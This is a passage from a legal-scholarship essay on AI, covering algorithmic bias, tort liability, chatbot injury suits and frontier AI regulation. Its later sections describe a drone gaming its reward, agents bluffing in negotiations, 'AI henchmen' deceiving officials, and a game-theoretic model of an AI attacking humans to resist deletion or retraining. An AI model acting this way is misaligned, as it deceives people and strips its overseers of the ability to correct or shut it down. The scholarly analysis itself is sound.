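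Some economists attribute the apparent gap on FHA loans to borrowers' choices about "points", an upfront fee that buys a lower rate. Others reply that lenders offered different combinations of fees and rates to different groups. Pricing is only part of the problem. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers pay over half a percentage point more than white borrowers on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. The main reason is that white borrowers are more likely to refinance or move when rates fall, which a successful discrimination suit over pricing would not change.

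### Harvard and pretrial risk scores

In October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill requiring the state to adopt a tool that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. *State v. Loomis* had involved a similar score used at sentencing. Eleven researchers at Harvard and MIT, including Christopher Bavitz of the Cyberlaw Clinic, replied with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017).

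Barabas and colleagues accepted that the tools might sometimes improve on existing practice, but they wanted the state to study them first. The bill had just one sentence on eliminating bias. They asked for fairness criteria, regular comparisons of predictions with results, and public access to the tools' workings. They also objected that most tools mix up different risks. A defendant who may miss a hearing because of mental illness needs different treatment from one who may attack somebody.

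The letter also warned of trade-offs that no tool could avoid. Suppose police later rearrest 50 out of 100 Black defendants and 20 out of 100 white defendants. A tool labels 60 of the Black defendants and 24 of the white defendants "high risk". In each group, it catches 80% of those later rearrested, and two-thirds of the people it labels high risk are rearrested, so it seems to treat the groups equally. But among defendants who were not rearrested, it wrongly labeled 20 of the 50 Black defendants (40%) and only 8 of the 80 white defendants (10%). When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot equalize all these measures at once. The difference in rates may itself reflect heavier policing of Black neighborhoods.

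In February 2018, as legislators were reconciling the House and Senate bills, the group sent a second letter opposing any mandate to adopt the tools (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*). The Cyberlaw Clinic says one of its students, Cullen O'Keefe, helped prepare it. He later moved into work on frontier AI risks.

Some of the researchers then took a harder line. In July 2019, Zittrain and 26 others signed a statement saying that pretrial tools had serious technical flaws and that none could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019). That October, Bavitz made a submission on a proposed state commission to study automated decisions in government, the Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) reports. The ACLU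 of Massachusetts was still asking for such a commission in July 2023, in its *Testimony in support of a commission on AI and automated decision making* (2023), although a separate commission on bail had by then examined the pretrial tools.

### The case for algorithms

In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Desmarais replied to the critics that there was no evidence the tools made racial bias worse, and that researchers should try to improve the tools. Judges have biases too, so the fair comparison is between judges who have a tool and judges who don't.

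Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School made a broader case with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who rejects a woman can give a false reason or may not know the real one, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man's name on the application. But if software made the decision, an investigator can run that test thousands of times. Investigators can also examine which outcome the designers chose for the software to predict and which data they used, and can calculate how much accuracy a fairer version would lose. The applicants in the call center example need that last figure at the third step.

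Sunstein's three co-authors had also worked on a simulation of bail decisions in New York City. They found that an algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Real judges can ignore a score or apply it unevenly, but the simulation is still good evidence that rejecting an imperfect tool can also harm Black defendants.

But outsiders usually can't run these tests. The New York police refused Georgetown's records request entirely, and companies protect their models as trade secrets. The tests would also miss some biases, because a model trained on unfair performance reviews can pass a check against those same reviews. Sunstein and his co-authors largely accepted the point about access. They argued that algorithms would make discrimination easier to detect only if the law required companies to keep the relevant records and make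 them available. California has moved in this direction, and since October 2025 it has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Sunstein's side has the better argument where such rules exist and someone enforces them, but elsewhere the advantage they claim for algorithms is mostly theoretical.

### Mobley v. Workday and the federal retreat

The leading court test of these ideas is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, some in emails that arrived at 2 a.m. He sued in 2023. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Vendor liability matters because the vendor, unlike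 most of its customers, can change the software.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims involving disability and California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). On November 10 Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of people (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). The company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to set them up. The hearing on the collective is scheduled for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

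Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The dispute over the collective could settle the matter in practice, because few applicants will be able to afford the statistical evidence that a disparate impact claim needs if they have to sue one by one.

Job applicants who sue over hiring software can expect little federal help. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied only on that theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and an executive order cannot remove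 it. However, a federal agency can demand a company's records before anyone files a lawsuit, while a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

States and cities have filled part of the gap. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools, and can fine violators up to $1,500 a day. The audits include selection rates for each race and sex, which plaintiffs struggle to get. In December 2025, though, state auditors found that the city was enforcing the requirement poorly.

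## The view that liability belongs to the people who build and use AI

Civil rights law helps people who can show that a system treated their group worse than others. Many people AI hurts can't show that, because the system would have failed anyone in their position. They can still sue under tort law, the main source of liability for injuries. Scholars at Stanford and Yale did much of the work applying tort law to AI. They agreed that courts should focus on the people and companies behind an AI system rather than the system itself, but differed on how much fault courts should require before making them pay.

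### Three claims over one chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, using a model that an AI company trained. A woman with high blood pressure asks whether she can take a cold remedy. The chatbot tells her it is safe, and she has a stroke after taking it for a week.

She could claim negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. She would have to prove that the pharmacy or the AI company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her stroke. If the pharmacy never tested the chatbot on common drug interactions, she has a good case. If it tested thoroughly and still missed a rare error, she may lose, even if she was badly hurt.

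She could also use products liability, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. A product can be defective because one copy was made incorrectly, because its design is unsafe, or because its warnings are inadequate. Design is probably her best argument. She would need to show that a reasonable alternative, such as a chatbot that checks its answers against a drug database, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. But courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, so she might first have to persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product.

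Her third option is to compare the chatbot to an employee. If a human pharmacist had carelessly given her the same answer at work, the chain would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him well. But a chatbot is not an employee, and a program cannot be careless in the way a person can. Companies have tried to benefit from this difference. In a small Canadian case in 2024, Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

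### Weighing a precaution against a risk

In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers two million questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads to an injury that costs $50,000 on average. That is 20 injuries and a loss of $1 million a year. Checking every answer against a drug database would cost $300,000 and prevent 16 of the injuries, which would have cost $800,000, so a pharmacy that skips the check is negligent. Also paying pharmacists $3 to review each answer would cost $6 million and prevent at most the other four injuries, which cost $200,000, so a court should not require it.

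Those four people would get nothing for negligence, because the pharmacy took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the pharmacy would owe them $200,000 a year. It still would not hire the pharmacists, but it would have a reason to look for a $50,000 fix that no outside lawyer has heard of. A court in a negligence case can judge only the precautions that the lawyers bring up. Some scholars would also add punitive damages for catastrophic risks.

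### Driverless cars and the problem of fault

One early reason the centers studied tort law was that robots could injure people. Ryan Calo, who was affiliated with both Stanford's Center for Internet and Society and Yale's Information Society Project, pointed out that robots can do physical harm and carry out tasks in ways nobody anticipates. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), he reviewed half a century of cases and found that mistaken ideas about robots had led judges to questionable or contradictory results.

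In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at more than 30 miles per hour with its emergency braking disabled, and the backup driver did not step in. In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) asked whether the driver should be held responsible for failing to take over, or Uber for putting her in that position. A jury could reasonably have blamed both, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

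Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor, and Bryan Casey was then a lecturer there and a fellow at the university's automotive research center. They argued that much of the law on remedies relies on human psychology. People fear prison and feel shame, but a machine responds to a legal penalty only if its programmers have included it in the machine's calculations. Blaming a self-driving car therefore achieves nothing, because its behavior depends on how it was programmed. If a programmer forbids the car to run red lights, it may sit still as a truck bears down on it. If the programmer instead assigns a high penalty to running a light, the car will sometimes run one when the alternatives carry a higher penalty.

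Lemley and Casey therefore wanted the law to focus less on moral fault and more on making companies bear the costs their machines impose on others. But they did not want manufacturers to pay for every crash. In most collisions between driverless cars and human drivers, the human ran into the driverless car, often after it did something legal but unexpected, like coming to a complete stop. If the manufacturer always paid, careless drivers would have less reason to change, and the manufacturer could not avoid liability for such crashes however much it spent on safety.

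They suggested judging a robot by its safety record compared with others of its type. Courts could protect cars that are much safer than average from liability and impose it for those that lag behind, or regulators could even shut down the worst 10% each year. The standard would rise as the technology improved. This approach suits cars, which all drive comparable miles. It would be harder to apply to chatbots, since companies would have to agree on what counts as an injury and disclose how many their chatbots cause. It could also excuse a dangerous product whose rivals are just as dangerous.

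Lemley and Casey describe another problem that the woman who had the stroke would face. The AI company might say that the chatbot left out the warning because the pharmacy told it to keep its answers short. The pharmacy might blame a contractor that adapted the model using poor data. Courts have long settled such disputes between suppliers, and in many states a jury can assign each company a percentage of the fault. But if a system keeps learning after its release, it may be impossible to tell whose decision caused the harm. The uncertainty also weakens deterrence, because none of the three companies will buy the $300,000 database check if each expects another to pay.

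### Balkin on the little person in the machine

Balkin (2016), in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, warned against what he called the homunculus fallacy, the belief that a little person inside the program has good or bad intentions. A jury that makes this mistake might ask whether the pharmacy's chatbot lied to the woman, when the better question is who decided to launch it without a drug check. The title refers to the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, which Balkin would replace with laws for the people who use robots.

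He proposed that a company has duties to both its users and the public. It should deal fairly and in good faith with its users, and it should avoid "algorithmic nuisance", his term for using computing power in ways that make the public bear the harm its business causes. Suppose a company sells background checks cheaply because it doesn't verify them, and some people lose jobs over crimes they did not commit. They never dealt with the company, and it meant them no harm, but they are harmed by how it keeps its prices low. He compared this to pollution, which is a useful comparison because we can hold a factory responsible for its smoke without proving that the owner meant to harm anyone.

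### Duties like a doctor's

The duties to users came from an idea that Balkin used in teaching free speech and privacy and described in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must put a client's interests first because the client depends on them and cannot easily check their work. Balkin thought companies that collect personal data are in a similar position. *Fiduciaries* (2020) summarizes his later version, in which these companies, and anyone they shared the data with, would owe users confidentiality, care and loyalty.

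A duty of loyalty covers more than ordinary tort law. If a man tells a chatbot about his drinking and the company uses this to sell him wine, he may have no injury that a court would recognize in a negligence case. But under Balkin's proposal, the company would have betrayed him, much as a doctor would by selling his medical records.

The main critics of the information fiduciary idea were Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they doubted that the idea could deal with companies whose business depends on pervasive surveillance, and feared that it would make people complacent about the power of large platforms. In *Symposium*, their summary of the essay, they pointed out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often profit from what is bad for users. A doctor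 needs your medical history to treat you, but Facebook does not need to track you across the internet to let you talk to your friends.

Balkin replied that his model is consistent with managers' duties to shareholders and that lawmakers should also reform antitrust law. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, added that corporate law would require directors to comply with duties to users, and that fiduciary law had already adapted to self-interested companies in asset management. Balkin and Tuch have the better argument about shareholders, since directors must obey other laws that reduce profits. The objection about the business model is harder to answer. If a company's revenue comes from advertisers, a judge would have to decide which uses of data are disloyal and which are just advertising. Tuch accepted that the duties needed to be more specific.

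More than a dozen Democratic senators proposed a version of information fiduciary duties in December 2018. The LPE Project's undated article *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary, and argued that the idea's value was as a model for legislation.

### Risky agents without intentions

Balkin returned to liability in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024), written with his Yale colleague Ian Ayres. The paper starts from a gap in existing law. Many rules on speech, copyright and crime apply only if someone acted with a certain state of mind. Today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape these rules by having a program do what an employee used to do.

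Courts already have two ways to judge people without knowing what they were thinking. They can treat someone as having intended the obvious results of an action, or they can compare the person's behavior with an outside standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the person's actual thoughts. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI, so that a company could not lower its duties by replacing a person with software. Where the law requires proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, the people behind an AI program would have to meet a standard of reasonable care. Where the law is already stricter, as it is for fiduciaries, the standard would stay the same.

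They then asked why the law ever considers people's state of mind, and concluded that the main reason is to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take the words. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. A chatbot has no freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

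Ayres and Balkin described three ways in which people can become liable:

- A company that uses an AI program answers for what it does on the company's behalf, as an employer does for an employee.
- A company that designs, trains or supervises a program carelessly answers for the resulting harm.
- A company that hosts a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

The first of these would help the woman who had the stroke. The pharmacy could not defend itself by saying it had chosen a respected supplier, because its liability would depend on whether the answer met the standard expected of a pharmacist.

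### Who answers for a false accusation

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation, harming someone's reputation with a false statement. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes, and the chatbot invents several. If he is a public figure, he would normally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. That test makes no sense for a program that predicts text. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the chatbot as a badly designed product.

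One company may have trained the model, a second adapted it, and a third offered it to the public. Each would owe the man a duty that depends on its role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter out harmful content, fix new problems as they appear, and warn users. They would also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, since some users will try to defame people. The user who typed the question also has a duty to take reasonable steps to check the answer before publishing it. If the user designed the question to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or not, a court should treat that as malice.

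This division is sensible, but it does not tell a court how to split the damages when all three companies were somewhat careless. It would also hold AI companies to a stricter standard than newspapers for statements about public figures. Liability can chill a machine's designers, even though Ayres and Balkin are right that it cannot chill the machine itself. A company that fears lawsuits may train its chatbot to refuse questions about a senator's real crimes as well as invented ones.

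A Georgia court decided a similar case in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. So the easier standard that Ayres and Balkin want would not have been enough for him to win. People suing an AI company also need technical evidence about precautions, and the company holds most of it.

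### Conduct that nobody chose

Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers trained to fly toward the center of a circle. It began flying out of the circle instead, which no one had chosen or expected. Whenever it had left the circle during tests, someone had switched it off and carried it back inside, so it had learned that leaving was a quick way to the middle.

A drone like this is a problem for negligence law because a company generally has to guard only against foreseeable risks. But courts do not usually require the exact sequence of events to be foreseeable. Engineers who know that trained systems often find unwanted shortcuts may be careless to fly one over a crowd, even if they could not have predicted which shortcut it would find.

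In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt and John Nay, who has been a fellow at Stanford's CodeX, consider what these surprises mean for intent. They argue that legal intent has never been a report on someone's inner thoughts. In a well-known Virginia case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court held him to it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Corporations have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent.

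Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while the people behind it remain responsible. They list five factors: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system could meet the standard for a tort claim but not for a criminal charge. Other scholars have proposed that AI agents themselves owe legal duties. Gervais and Nay reject making AI a legal person, partly because it would let the humans in control shift the blame.

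They also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to set up a web server while the researchers' software caused a series of failures, such as missing files and damaged settings. Over 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software license 100 times and always reached a deal. The agents regularly bluffed, for example by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions.

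The experiments are weak evidence about intent. Sticking to an assigned task may just show that the agent follows instructions, and an AI coding tool designed, ran and first evaluated both experiments with little human direction. They are more useful as evidence of what companies should expect. A business that lets an AI agent negotiate can hardly claim surprise when the agent bluffs, and under ordinary agency law a business is generally liable for false statements its agent makes within the agent's authority. Gervais and Nay add that a company that knows about such behavior and uses the system in a dangerous setting without safeguards may be reckless as well as negligent.

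They present Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that AI cannot have intentions, so responsibility must always lead back to a human. In practice the two positions are close, because Ayres and Balkin also let courts attribute intent to programs where necessary, and under both approaches a person or company pays.

### The chatbot injury cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most important American ruling on these questions so far. A 14-year-old Florida boy took his own life after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother alleged that the company had designed the chatbot to keep him talking, and that it did not direct him to help when he spoke of suicide. The company replied that the chatbot was a tool for users' creative expression and that its words were protected speech.

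In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she had not found that the design made the boy dependent on the chatbot, although Gervais and Nay sometimes write as if she had. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with the boy's mother and several other families, so there was no verdict on the design and no appeals court ruling on speech.

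The judge's distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because the information in a book is not a product. In 2021 the same court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. The filter was clearly a design feature separate from anyone's message, and so are age checks and time limits on a chatbot. A chatbot's affectionate tone, however, is part of its words, so a company can more plausibly argue that a lawsuit about tone is a lawsuit about speech.

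Companies may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child was the company's own expression, so the law did not protect the company. Gervais and Nay think the argument is even stronger for chatbots, because they generate their answers. But the more plaintiffs insist that the words belong to the company, the easier it is for the company to claim free speech rights in them.

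The parents of a 16-year-old California boy sued OpenAI in August 2025, a few months after his suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from his family. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The argument about the terms of use seems weak, because a company can foresee that distressed teenagers will try to evade safeguards. Causation is harder, because lawyers would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life.

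More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a suit that, like the pharmacy example, involves medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license. If a court compares ChatGPT to a medical guidebook, the 1991 mushroom ruling would help OpenAI. But a guidebook does not work out a dosing schedule for a particular patient. If the parents can prove that ChatGPT did, they will have a strong argument for holding OpenAI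 to the standard of a doctor.

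## The view that law must address frontier capabilities before harm

Another group of legal scholars argues that the law must deal with frontier capabilities before anyone is hurt. The families suing OpenAI and Character.AI went to court after someone had died, but these scholars are concerned with harms too large for any court to put right, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Some of them would apply the law directly to AI systems as well as to the people who build and use them.

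### Early legal writing on advanced AI

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago, discussed superintelligent machines in *Catastrophe* (2004), alongside asteroids, bioterrorism and particle accelerator accidents. He wanted governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to disasters that had never happened. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people would cause an average of 8,000 deaths a year, which would justify serious spending even though it will almost certainly not happen next year.

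Nobody can estimate such odds well, so Posner also suggested working backward from what governments already spend. If a government spends $10 million a year to prevent a loss of $1,000 trillion, it is acting as if the yearly chance of that loss were one in 100 million. Experts can at least say whether that seems too low.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis of Northwestern University's law school took the prospect of human-level AI seriously but opposed a ban on developing it. He thought a ban would be impossible to enforce worldwide and would let more dangerous countries take the lead. He preferred government funding for research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not turn against people. Such funding could not make companies use any better safety methods it produced.

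In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016, the practicing lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. To pressure companies into seeking certification, he would make them strictly liable for harm from uncertified systems but liable only for negligence if the system was certified. Scherer also distinguished two dangers that lawyers tended to treat as one. The person legally responsible for a system may lose control of it while others can still stop it, or nobody may be able to stop it at all. Liability can deal with the first danger but offers little protection against the second.

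### The 2024 research agenda

In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Eight legal scholars, none of them based at the five schools, then published a list of research questions, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). They defined their subject as large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom" and argued that lawyers have skills that AI safety needs.

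One is experience with what economists call the principal-agent problem. A homeowner who hires a roofer wants a roof that lasts, but she pays for one that looks finished. She cannot watch every nail going in, and no contract can cover everything that might go wrong. Lawyers have dealt with this for centuries with inspections, warranties, limits on authority and duties of loyalty. AI developers face a similar problem, called alignment, in getting a system to do what people actually want. For example, the drone that flew out of its circle was, in effect, rewarded for the wrong thing.

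The comparison has limits. A roofer fears losing his license and knows without being told not to set fire to the house. Lemley and Casey noted that machines have no such fear of their own. Inspections and limits on authority therefore seem more likely to work on AI than threats.

Arbel and colleagues also pointed out that lawyers are trained to write rules for complex systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict. Bank regulators, for example, do not know which loans will fail, but they can require banks to hold enough capital to survive when some do.

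The agenda asks whether safety rules should apply to the engineer, the company or the AI system, and whether regulators should step in during research, at the AI lab, or when somebody puts the system to a particular use. Suppose a new model can break into the software that runs water plants. Lawmakers could regulate:

- **The developer.** The company would have to guard the model against theft and follow a safety plan, even if it never released the model. But it could follow its plan carefully and still build something dangerous.
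- **The model.** Someone would have to test its hacking ability before release, and a regulator could refuse a license. This targets the danger itself, but it depends on good tests, and Arbel and colleagues ask how anyone can audit a system that may be deceitful.
- **The use.** The law would punish anyone who attacked a water plant, as it already does, and could require the plants to improve their security. Criminals would ignore the prohibition, and many plants would take years to fix their software.

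Rules on use work much better for hiring software than for frontier models, because the employer is easy to find and usually wants to obey the law. This difference is a large part of the case for acting earlier on frontier models. It doesn't show that every AI system needs a license, and the agenda leaves the choice open.

It also raises legal problems that an engineer might miss. If the government shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, it might have to compensate the owner for taking private property. If AI companies agreed with each other to slow down, they might violate antitrust law.

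### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a rule for the AI system itself. The paper concerns AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It proposes that the law require these agents to be designed to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. O'Keefe was the student who had worked on Harvard's second letter about pretrial scores, and Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School.

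O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever doing so serves their owners' interests. A henchman would obey the law when getting caught would hurt its owner too much, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it could be a better criminal than a human accomplice, because it would have no selfish reason to testify against its owner, who might also be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for henchmen unless the law intervenes, partly because many ordinary people would not mind if their agents broke the law in small ways for them.

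Their best example involves a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and his sight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages for her. But suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The agent is not a "person" he can sue, the state itself is immune, and the medical staff are not to blame because the agent deceived them. He could sue the officials who installed the agent, but he would have to prove that they themselves ignored a serious risk.

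The example does not require superintelligence. Immunity had already protected the agency supervisors in the Michigan benefits case, and replacing more officials with software would leave more people without a remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about dictatorship. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. A government staffed by AI henchmen would lose that protection.

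O'Keefe and colleagues answer the common objection that law is made for humans, and that a program is only a tool, by arguing that rights and duties can be separated. A young child has many legal rights and few duties, and an AI agent could have duties without any rights. They would call such an agent a "legal actor" rather than a legal person. They write that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

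Most crimes also require a state of mind, such as intent. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its training and the reasoning it wrote out before acting, although such reasoning is not always reliable. Another option is to leave out the mental element. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property will not commit fraud, whatever it knows. This works well as a design rule because an engineer needs to know which behavior to prevent and doesn't need to judge how much blame the agent deserves. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people behind the program to an objective standard.

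Vague laws are harder to deal with, because an agent that follows its own reading of a statute may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict what a court would decide, as federal judges do when they apply unsettled state law. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that an agent could not treat an act as legal because it expected to bribe the judge. But courts almost never hear cases about some of the rules that bind the president and federal agencies, including many on the use of military force, so agents would have little basis for a prediction in some of the situations where refusal matters most.

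O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related difficulty but do not resolve it. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch. If AI agents have to accept these interpretations, a president could defeat the safeguard with a convenient legal opinion. If they don't, software would override an elected official's reading of the law. An independent court could settle such disputes quickly, but that would give a lot of power to whichever judges heard the cases. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

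The proposal also depends on having decent laws. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that in a dictatorship, law-following agents could help the police find dissidents. Even in a democracy, the proposal would not require agents to obey every law, because murder and constitutional violations matter far more than jaywalking, and an agent that refused to take any legal risk would be of little use.

They would enforce the rule by requiring proof that an agent follows the law before it takes on a sensitive government job. They are less certain about private companies, for which they consider disclosure, liability and licensing. The government could also require chips that will not run uncertified agents. Scherer had worried that people could develop AI out of regulators' sight. That is less of a problem for the most advanced systems, because they run on specialized chips, usually in large data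 centers, and few companies make those chips.

### Rights for AI as a way to avoid conflict

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, doubt that duties alone could restrain a capable AI with goals of its own (*AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2026). They accept that it might be wise to ban such systems until researchers can make them safe, but expect political and international obstacles. So they ask what the law could do if companies build them anyway.

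Today an AI system is its company's property. The company can delete or retrain it as soon as a better version is available, and the police and courts would side with the company. An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its own goals would have a reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment would not deter it further, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, AI and humans. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. If humans shut the AI down or retrain it, that counts as an attack. The exact payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

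| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

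One possible solution is to give AI a few basic protections, such as a right not to be needlessly deleted. Humans could still make it work for them all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets 1,500, and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys and there is peace. But the peace is fragile, because the AI would fight if exploitation left it with only 900. The AI would also have to trust humans to keep honoring its rights as the technology changed, even though each protection hurts humans about as much as it helps the AI.

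Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Humans might offer computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Both sides would gain from the deal and would lose future deals if they fought. A single contract not to destroy each other would be useless because nobody would be left to enforce it, but many small contracts could work because a court can enforce each one.

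Suppose trade would add 300 a year to each side's 3,000. An AI that attacked peaceful humans would gain 2,000 immediately but lose the trade. After seven years the trade would have brought it 2,100, so a patient AI would do better by keeping the peace. But an AI that expected humans to attack would still prefer to attack, because it would end up with 1,000 instead of nothing. In this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side also needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. Salib and Goldstein think law can help create that expectation by giving everyone the same rules to coordinate around.

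Trade requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that humans could, even if AI became better at everything, because AI's time might be too valuable to spend on some tasks. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than her assistant still benefits from leaving the typing to him. This is a good argument that some trade would continue, but it does not show that people would earn enough from it to live on. The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI as another. It covers only AI with roughly human abilities, and a system that could easily overpower everybody might not need contracts.

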